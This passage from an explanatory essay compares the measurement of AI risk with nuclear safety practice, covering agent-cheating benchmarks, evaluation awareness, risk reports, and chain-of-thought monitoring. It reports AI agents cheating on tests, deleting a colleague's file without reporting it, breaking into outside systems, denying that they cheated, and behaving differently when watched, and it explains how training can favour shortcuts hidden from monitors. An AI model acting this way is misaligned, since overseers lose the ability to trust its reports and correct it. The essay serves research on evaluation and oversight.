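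An AI safety researcher makes a similar case in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argues that companies will not promote Bob straight from mock dictator to real one. He will first be an intern, a junior employee, a manager of other Bobs, and perhaps an actual mayor. To surprise everyone at the end, he would have to hide his intentions perfectly at every stage while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects failures to grow visibly along the way. People might ignore them, but then humanity would have wasted many chances rather than had only one.

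Others in the discussion reply that fixing every visible failure would not show whether developers' methods work on an AI capable of taking over. Developers could find that out only by building such an AI, and they could not try again if it went badly. Another commenter answers that a change of conditions does not by itself show that a method will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

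The disagreement is about whether strong AI will be similar enough to weak AI for lessons from one to apply to the other. Fermi could learn about a large pile from small ones because he had a theory of how k, the neutron multiplication factor, changed with size. Without such a theory for AI, developers can still watch how failures change from one generation to the next, and that would be useful evidence if the trend continued. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it would not be proof. But their confidence that the trend will break also depends on a theory of how AI minds change, and they say nobody has a good one.

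### Why software is harder to contain than reactors

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also conclude that the differences outweigh the similarities, but they base this on how dangerous technology spreads and don't assume a superintelligence. Reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, and intelligence agencies watch the few states that have nuclear weapons. But once a developer publishes a capable AI model, very little can stop people from using it, and they can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means some further training on new data.

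*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) adds that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model spreads cheaply once its weights are released. Finding out what a rival has built may also be harder with AI. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that British and American aircraft detected a secret Soviet nuclear explosion by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. AI training leaves no such trace in the air, and the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models shocked foreign observers.

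Klyman and Piliero also contrast who develops the two technologies and what they are used for. Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero also see a sharp line between peaceful and military nuclear activity that AI lacks, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This second contrast matters for arms control but much less for accidents, because nuclear accidents also happened at plants making reactor fuel.

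Klyman and Piliero's argument about copying, however, bears directly on the accident record. Evacuation worked at Y-12 because the uranium stayed in its drum while the workers moved away. If an AI system's weights can be copied to a thousand places by the evening, there may be no single place to evacuate. Klyman and Piliero think governments can control one ingredient, the advanced chips used for training. For models that already exist, they would rather limit what states do with them. They cite an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but let both navies keep their ships. They also want companies to assess risks before release, so they would keep some of the nuclear playbook even though they call it inadequate.

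### Damage that builds up slowly

Other critics think the comparison with nuclear disaster makes people look for the wrong kind of harm. In *Today's AI Threat*, an essay carried by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) respond to a statement in which AI researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They say the comparison treats AI like the immediate effects of a nuclear attack, an image from the early Cold War. Scientists later also came to worry about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail far from any explosion.

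Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI resembles this second danger more, because its effects pass through several connected systems and are hard to predict. They believe these effects have begun, as AI-generated disinformation spreads distrust, recommendation algorithms increase polarisation, and synthetic media weaken people's shared sense of what is real. They also fear that all-or-nothing thinking about AI could recreate the mindset that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

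A more detailed version of the argument compares AI to pollution. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) begins with PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed this and later evidence, and by the time public research had caught up, the chemicals were in water supplies and people's blood. The essay predicts that some AI harms will follow this pattern. A candidate can complain if a hiring system openly rejects them. But if the system ranks certain people slightly lower each time they apply for a job, no single decision reveals the disadvantage, which may be just as serious over a career. A study might show that the group had suffered, but not which of its members would otherwise have got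 a job.

Better measurement might not end the argument. By the 1970s American agencies could detect chemicals at a few parts per billion, but they drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, known as the Red Book, recommended separating the question of how much harm a substance causes from the question of what to do about it. The forever-chemicals essay proposes the same separation for AI, so that a developer cannot pass off a commercial decision to release a model as a scientific finding that it is safe.

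One of the essay's examples is nuclear. Radiation regulators have long assumed that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. They need an assumption because effects at low doses are hard to detect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider this one and to adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. According to the essay, the order cited no supporting evidence. The essay objects that the choice of starting assumption largely determines the conclusion.

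The nuclear industry has always had to deal with slow harm as well as accidents, which weakens the claim that slow AI harm falls outside nuclear experience. Mayak's early workers are an example, and a cancer caused by radiation in such a workforce looks like any other cancer. The slowness of some AI harm is a better argument against using criticality accidents as the only model. An alarm that sounds at the start of a chain reaction would not have protected anyone from a routine, steady dose. To protect workers from that, a plant needs exposure records and decades of health studies, and AI has no agreed unit for recording exposure.

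The essay admits that its analogy also has limits. The list of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation does not change, but developers keep releasing new AI models, and a small adjustment can make a model much less safe. Unlike restrictions on solvents, restrictions on systems that produce text and images also affect free expression.

### Where the two arguments conflict

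The two groups would spend the next few years differently. If the danger is a sudden and final failure, the priority is to stop before it happens, and a thirty-year health study is no use. If the danger is gradual, damage accumulates while people wait for a dramatic threshold. Mowshowitz argues for the first priority, saying that deepfakes and job losses may get ugly but society can respond afterwards and fix them. PFAS are a reason to doubt this, because the chemicals are still in the water decades after toxicologists first noticed a problem.

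Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with the forever-chemicals essay about who should be in charge. The essay argues that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are mostly asking for arms control and a small group of experts with security clearance. It says the public should help decide which risks are acceptable, and warns that experts lose trust when they dismiss harms that people see in their own lives. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor advanced chips and prohibit research towards superintelligence, which would leave less to local judgement.

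Both could be right about different systems, since a biased hiring tool and a superintelligence are different hazards. They also use some of the same examples. According to Mowshowitz, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites leaded petrol, a slow poison that companies kept selling for years despite clear warning signs. DuPont hid its rat studies, and OceanGate fired the man who objected. Writers who consider AI unlike anything nuclear thus keep describing the same failure that the Los Alamos review found in the plants, where managers did not act on what someone already knew.

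### Four claims to test

The view that AI is too different for nuclear lessons to apply combines four claims about AI hazards, and each could be true without the others.

| Claim about AI | The nuclear contrast | Evidence that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can measure the hazard | Instruments detect radiation, and theory explains the readings | Test results that reliably predict how a model behaves in use |
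| The hazard adapts | Uranium does not react to inspection | Models that behave the same whether or not they can recognise a test |
| The hazard spreads by copying | A chain reaction stays where the material is | Controls that keep dangerous models in a few known places |
| Developers cannot learn by trial and error | Plants changed their practice after accidents that most workers survived | Failures that grow gradually and have causes developers can find and remove |

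Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends most on the claims that AI can adapt and that developers can't rely on trial and error. Developers could catch a dangerous AI beforehand if it behaved the same in tests as in use, and they could study a failure if they survived it. Klyman and Piliero's argument depends mainly on the claim about copying, which could hold even for a model with no goals. The slow-harm argument requires only a weaker form of two claims: that measurement is difficult and disputed, and that the lessons of a mistake come after millions of people have been exposed to it.

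The claims, if true, would also weaken different nuclear practices. Alarms and material accounting would lose the most if nobody could measure the hazard, and evacuation would lose the most if the system could spread by copying. Adaptation would do more to weaken inspection, because a system might pass every inspection and still be dangerous. Self-reporting would be much less useful if nobody could recover from the first serious mistake, though it would still help with smaller mistakes before then.

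## Whether the hazard can be measured

Alarms, accounting and fixed risk limits borrowed from nuclear practice would be of little use if nobody could measure the danger of an AI system. But AI developers can measure more than critics claim, and nuclear operators missed dangerous conditions even with good instruments.

### What a radiation detector provides

A Geiger counter contains a tube of gas with a high voltage across it. A ray or particle entering the tube knocks electrons off some of the gas atoms, and the voltage turns this into a pulse of current, which the instrument counts. To convert counts to a dose rate, a technician puts the instrument at a measured distance from a radioactive source whose strength a standards laboratory has established, and corrects the display until it shows the known dose rate. The technician can then check the instrument at another distance. Doubling the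 distance from a small source cuts the dose rate to a quarter, so an instrument that shows 8 microsieverts an hour at one metre should show 2 at two metres.

Because of this calibration, two technicians measuring in the same spot will get nearly the same reading in sieverts, even if they have different opinions of the plant's managers. An inspector can compare that reading with one from another country or decade.

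The instrument still has to suit the type and strength of the radiation. A counter built for gamma rays may miss neutrons. In a very strong field, the pulses in a Geiger tube overlap, and some counters then read far too low. At Chernobyl in 1986, most of the available meters read no higher than 3.6 roentgens (roughly 0.03 sieverts) an hour, and managers passed that figure on as if it were the true level.

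### The Windscale thermocouples

The Windscale fire began during a procedure meant to keep the reactor safe. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place in graphite, and the displaced atoms store energy that can come out suddenly as heat. So the operators periodically warmed the graphite above its usual temperature to let the atoms slip back and release the energy gradually. They did this by running the reactor at low power with little cooling air.

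On 7 October 1957, operators began heating Pile No. 1 to release energy stored in its graphite. By the next morning the release seemed to be dying away, so they heated the pile again. Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's atomic weapons research, chaired the inquiry, which interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in nine days. Its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017) attributes the accident to the second heating being applied too soon and too fast.

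The operators had been watching thermocouples, which are junctions of two metals whose voltage depends on temperature. The thermocouples on the uranium sat where the fuel was hottest in normal running, but during the heating procedure the hottest point was about seven feet away. The committee found that the true rise in temperature could be 40 per cent above the recorded one.

Degrees Celsius are well defined and thermocouples are reliable. The operators' readings were accurate, but they were taken in the wrong place. Anyone who knew about the error could have corrected the readings by multiplying them by 1.4, a figure engineers could work out because they understood how heat was distributed in the reactor. However, nothing on the temperature chart showed that the readings needed correcting.

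Two days after the second heating, when the reactor should have been cooling, the temperature at one thermocouple was still rising and instruments in the chimney detected radioactivity. The remote scanner for finding burst fuel had jammed. Operators finally removed a plug from the reactor face, looked in, and saw fuel glowing red.

### Uranium nobody was looking for

At Novosibirsk in 1997, nobody monitored the uranium crust that had been growing in the flat tanks. Staff relied on the tanks' shape for safety, but the walls had bulged.

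The plant's radiation alarms sounded when the chain reaction started, but alarms of that kind cannot detect a crust that has not yet reached criticality, so McLaughlin and colleagues still counted the event among their 22 accidents. A gamma-ray detector could have revealed the crust. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and a technician can hold a detector against the outside of a tank to estimate how much is inside. The equipment and the unit of measurement both existed, but somebody would have had to suspect the tanks before using them.

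### Measuring dose and tracing harm

Investigators may know the dose from a nuclear accident quite precisely and still not know whom it harmed. After the Windscale fire, scientists could measure iodine-131 in milk and estimate how much had reached people's thyroid glands. To estimate the number of cancers, researchers multiply the population's total dose by a risk factor derived mainly from people who received much larger doses, such as atomic bomb survivors.

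Regulators commonly assume that one sievert of radiation adds about five percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. On that assumption, giving a million people one extra millisievert each would cause about 50 deaths. About 250,000 of the same people would die of cancer anyway, and no medical test can tell which deaths the radiation caused.

A commonly quoted estimate is that the 1957 Windscale fire caused about 240 cancers, perhaps 100 of them fatal. Nobody can identify the people affected, and looking for them as a group has not worked well either. *A geographical study of thyroid cancer incidence in north-west England* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2016) found more thyroid cancer than expected among people from Cumbria who had been under 20 at the time of the fire. But it found a similar excess in people born between 1959 and 1963, after the radioactive iodine had decayed,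 and concluded that the pattern did not fit an effect of the accident.

This weakens one contrast between the two fields. Critics who worry about slow AI harm point out that nobody can trace a lost job to one small bias in a hiring system, but doctors cannot trace a cancer to Windscale either. The fields differ in how readily exposure can be measured. Radiation specialists could estimate each group's dose in a shared unit, then apply a risk factor from studies done elsewhere. Someone investigating the hiring system would first have to decide what counted as exposure.

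### What testers can measure in AI

AI testing works best when success leaves a result that anyone can check. In a common kind of cybersecurity test, testers hide a piece of text called a flag behind a security puzzle, and a model passes if it reports the flag. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that Anthropic reported pass rates close to 100 per cent for its model Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of such puzzles.

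Testers can check whether a model reported the right flag by comparing its answer with the text they hid. Another laboratory could set the same puzzles under the same conditions and expect a similar pass rate. But a pass does not show how the model got the flag, and an attack on a defended company might go differently.

What a model tends to do is harder to measure than what it can do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers run each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still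 using and finished without filing a report.

The cheating test covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. All the models faced the same scenarios, so a nearly eightyfold gap is good evidence of a real difference between them. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which makes it hard for developers to train a model on the answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, cheated as often in ordinary use, a company giving it 10,000 tasks a day would still get about 80 cheats a day.

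These rates are sound measurements of behaviour in 25 scenarios, but most people want to use them to predict what a model would do when more is at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley 2026) relays the claim that such a link exists. There is some evidence for it. Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. But nobody knows how to convert a number of deleted files into a chance of sabotage, the way the maker of a Geiger counter can convert counts into microsieverts.

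### Four figures for cheating

Measurements of cheating also disagree when testers count different things. Kouremetis compared audits of models taking cybersecurity tests. The American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from Cybench, and another study had found it in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. Kouremetis's own study found it in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts.

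The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, but the three figures measure different quantities. NIST divided by all the logs, including failures, while the other two divided by successes only. The auditors also looked at different sets of runs. Two teams in a nuclear plant could similarly report dose per hour and dose per shift, but they would have a standard unit to convert to.

Kouremetis's study shows that careful auditing can reveal when models pass a test without solving it honestly. It ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and examined each of the 1,518 records. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 per cent of the time. In other passing runs, they had looked up published solutions or read the answer from a file in the testing system. As a measure of hacking skill, the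 pass rate would have overrated some models by up to five times.

The measured tendency to cheat depended on the instructions. When the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the tendency fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent overall, but four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions. Asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for an audit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

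### Incidents in unsearched records

In 2026 Anthropic had a problem like the one at Novosibirsk. Several Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a setup error connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did and wrote, and found three such incidents. The search had left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. In August, staff came across these transcripts while gathering material for an outside evaluator and found a fourth incident, from January.

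Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others at least as serious. Finding the known cases again was a useful check on the method, much like testing a radiation counter on a source of known strength. But there were only four cases, all from tests built by the same outside partner, so the check is weaker evidence that the method would find unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

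A filter can also fail unnoticed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that an automated screen for chemical and biological weapons requests had an eleven-month gap in coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company raised its estimate of that risk after the fact.

### Single answers and consistent ones

An accurate average test score can hide the failures that matter for safety. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it has about an 86 per cent chance of getting five answers in a row right, but only about a 5 per cent chance of getting a hundred in a row right.

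Real mistakes may not occur at random. If most of them came from one kind of question, a model could be nearly perfect at some jobs and unreliable at others, and its average score would not show which jobs it was unreliable at.

For a company choosing a writing assistant, the average result may be more useful than the worst one. But in a plant that handles plutonium, one bad transfer among thousands can kill, and one bad action by an agent that can delete files or send payments can also do serious harm. Testers can account for this fairly easily, mostly by asking the same thing several times and reporting the worst result along with the average.

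### Tests that become too easy

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to giving AI ability a unit. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

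The measure is easy to misread because it uses a familiar unit, hours. One of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that people overstate its precision and take it for the time a model can work by itself, when it refers to human labour. The estimates also become less precise as models improve. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks left that could separate the model from a stronger one, and METR had guessed the human time for many of those instead of measuring it.

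The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, while the Windscale thermocouples were out by 40 per cent. A Geiger tube fails in a similar way when the radiation field is too strong, and the remedy is a detector with a higher range. METR has done the equivalent by writing harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new set for publicly available models. But each extension takes more work than the one before. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work.

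Many important abilities also have no answer key, and longer tasks do not solve that problem. METR's November update therefore included work that needs judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are getting better at hard-to-score work too, but this finding rests on the opinions of a panel of METR employees, and a different panel might disagree.

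Tests tend to cluster where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much, because computers can verify answers in these subjects, which also makes them the easiest to train on. The thermocouples at Windscale were likewise sensibly placed for normal running, and the error appeared when conditions changed.

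### Judging a risk to be low

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both what the model can do and whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* discusses misalignment at length and gives its conclusions in words. It considers severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each of four supporting arguments, which draw on sources such as experience with earlier models and direct tests.

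Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but how strong depends on whether they share a flaw. Suppose each of the four arguments halves the odds of misalignment. Together they cut the odds sixteenfold if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than one argument if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, such as that models behave normally when they recognise a test. Readers cannot do this calculation from words such as "unlikely", or tell how much changed when the company moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in this one.

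METR reviewed that part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

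An inspector who agreed with a plant's dose figure, but doubted that its dosimeters could register a higher one, would not let the plant carry on as before. The review was light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing. The reason for the agreement still matters, because the reassurance came from the models' limited abilities, which testers can measure fairly well, and those limits are disappearing. Once the models are capable enough, the argument will have to rest on evidence about their aims, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence inadequate.

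In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development as "very low", based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the rating, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it. The rating was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

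By the autumn, METR and Anthropic interpreted much the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but said the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so nobody else can try to settle the question.

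### Instruments, units and calibration

Some AI measurements are nearly as reliable as a radiation reading, while others are closer to an opinion.

| What people measure | Unit | What they can check it against | Whether two testers would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose | Sieverts | A source of known strength | Yes, with calibrated instruments |
| Success in a hacking test | Share of attempts that pass | The flag that the testers hid | Yes, on the same puzzles |
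| Cheating | Share of runs or of successes | An auditor's reading of each transcript | Only if they count the same things |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | People's times on the same tasks | Roughly, but poorly for the strongest models |
| Risk from misalignment | Words such as "low" | Nothing agreed | Perhaps on the rating, less so on the reasons |

There is no common unit partly because testers haven't agreed on one. If they all reported cheating as a share of all runs, their figures would be easier to compare. A more serious problem is that equal differences in the figures may not mean equal differences in danger. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature, whereas one more point on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) might reflect a trivial improvement or a huge one. Scores can still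 rank models, which is enough for a customer choosing between them, but a regulator setting a limit needs to know how far below it a model is.

Calibration is the more serious gap, because nobody has a set of AI systems whose level of danger is already known. Researchers can make a partial substitute by deliberately training a fault into a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, failed. The experiment tested auditing methods against a known answer, much as a reference source is used to test a Geiger counter. However, an aim that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, whereas caesium-137 is the same substance in a laboratory as in a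 leak.

Engineers can sometimes calculate a hazard instead of measuring it, as they do when they estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for AI. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates and combine those rates. A trained model can't be divided this way, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. The paper proposes estimating likelihood only to the nearest order of magnitude and writing down every assumption. An estimate that rough would still be useful if a model's risk were a thousand times above or below a limit, but not if it were close to the limit.

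Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks it is too early even to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists with no stake in the company can draw their own conclusions.

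Publication would partly do for readers what calibration does for users of a radiation detector, since they would no longer have to trust the person taking the measurement. The Penney inquiry shows how secrecy prevents outside checks even when the measurements are good. The British government based a White Paper on the committee's findings in November 1957 but kept the report itself from the public until January 1988, so for thirty years outside engineers could not look up how far the thermocouples had been from the hottest fuel.

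## Whether the hazard changes when it is watched

Publishing a measurement does little good if the thing measured behaves differently when nobody is measuring it. Radiation measurements rarely have this problem. How readily uranium sustains a chain reaction depends on its amount, shape and surroundings, and a detector on the wall has no noticeable effect on these. People standing close to the uranium do affect the reaction by reflecting neutrons, but engineers can calculate this effect, and it is the same whether or not those people are taking measurements.

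The text an AI model receives may contain signs that somebody is testing the model. Researchers call the ability to detect these signs evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when those signs are present, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

Watching can also change a model during training, even if the model never recognises a test. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. If they penalise bad behaviour only when a monitor detects it, training favours bad behaviour that the monitor misses. More realistic tests would be harder for the model to recognise, but they would not remove a habit that training had already produced.

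### How well models recognise tests

In 2024 Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find a piece of information in a long text. The model found it and wrote that somebody might have put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) recounts that episode and measures the ability more systematically. The researchers assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions that users had made public. They showed these to 12 models and asked closed questions about each transcript, for example whether its likely purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure the model's performance. A question that worked well on one model could work badly on another, so they chose up to five for each model from a list of 20 and averaged the answers into a score.

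Each model's result is given as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's) the newest model scored highest. Companies have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

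A model may score highly partly because it recognises a writing style. Li and colleagues found that 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores on real transcripts depended on which model had written them. In one comparison of six models, all six rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A careless tester could therefore mistake an ability to recognise Claude's style for an ability to recognise tests. The researchers partly corrected for this.

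Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can tell a test from real use when asked may never consider the question unprompted. But the limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. A model hiding the ability could give wrong answers.

Smaller models are worse at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) tested 37 models that anyone can download. When asked to sort 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by only about 0.07.

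Much of this skill came from recognizing the layout of test questions. The researchers used another set of 5,733 prompts, in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score on this set was 0.622. One of Google's Gemma 2 models fell from 0.676 on the ordinary transcripts to 0.508, which is close to chance. Testers could probably fool many of these small models by rewriting their tests in a chattier style. This is less likely to work on the strongest models, which can use more than the layout.

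### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test without behaving differently. To find out whether context affects behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, each in five versions. One was the original, and the other four added framing, such as a statement that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response. Another AI model judged whether each reply complied.

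Across 35 models and four framings, only 21 of the 140 comparisons with the original showed a statistically significant change. Some of those changes were large. Qwen2-7B, a mid-sized model, complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was framed as a hypothetical. Noise in the testing software cannot explain shifts of that size, because identical harmless prompts produced an average difference of 0.14 points.

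The averages do not fit the simple story that models behave well for an audience. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests and 13.2 per cent when they were told about a grader. But they complied with only 12.2 per cent when they were told that the situation was real. If they had been behaving well merely because someone was marking them, that figure should have gone up. (A sentence insisting that a situation is real may, admittedly, look like part of a test.)

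The researchers studied one model more closely with 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the task was real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5 per cent under the real version to 10.7 per cent under the hypothetical one, but compliance barely rose, from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so the drop in refusals does not show a substantial loss of caution.

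Nayan and colleagues also found that models better at recognising tests tended to be less swayed by framing. The rank correlation was −0.79, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The relationship held when they controlled for model size, and among instruction-trained models alone. At least among models this small, one that recognises tests well does not necessarily behave differently when tested.

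The strongest models give more cause for concern. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often stated that it was being tested.

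No standard correction can fix such results, because recognising a test may change a model's behaviour in either direction. According to Li and colleagues, a model might behave better because someone is checking, or worse because actions in a simulation have no consequences. It might also underperform deliberately to hide an ability, or cheat because it knows that the task is a test. The Windscale thermocouples erred in a known direction, but a tester who knows that a model has recognised a test may not know whether to adjust the result up or down.

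### What models register without writing it down

The simplest way to tell whether a model has noticed a test is to read what it writes. In a study that appeared in August, Heidari and colleagues compared the text with the model's internal state to check how much this method misses. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers in a series of layers. A probe is a simple formula that uses those numbers to estimate something, such as whether the text looks like a test.

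The researchers built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled real use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other resembled a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). They recorded the model's internal numbers for both and averaged the differences across the pairs. The result was a direction from "test" to "real use", and they could score any new prompt by how far the model's numbers lay along that direction.

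They tried this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated ordinary chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. At some other layers it did worse than chance. The result shows that the information was present somewhere in each model, but not that the model was using it.

The researchers then collected 3,000 replies from each model to questions from the honesty test and had another AI model grade each reply for signs that the model knew it was being tested. For every model, at least 93.9 per cent of replies showed no such signs. The few replies that did were not mainly responses to the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. The correlation between the probe's scores and these signs was always below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did as well as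 the probe.

A monitor that searched these replies for remarks about being tested would therefore have found very little, even though the models' internal numbers differed between tests and chats. Such remarks are more common in some other models. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic saw them rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of remarks is weak evidence that it has not recognised one.

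### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, found that GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, could catch the newer o3-mini cheating at programming tasks by reading its reasoning. This could be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. The study also found that penalising a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat helped, as long as the training pressure was light.

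Suppose an honest attempt at a task scores 6 points on average and a shortcut that fools the marking software scores 10. The developer deducts 5 points if the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut that the model mentions now scores 5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still scores 10. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so over many rounds it will favour the unmentioned shortcut. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone or know that a monitor exists.

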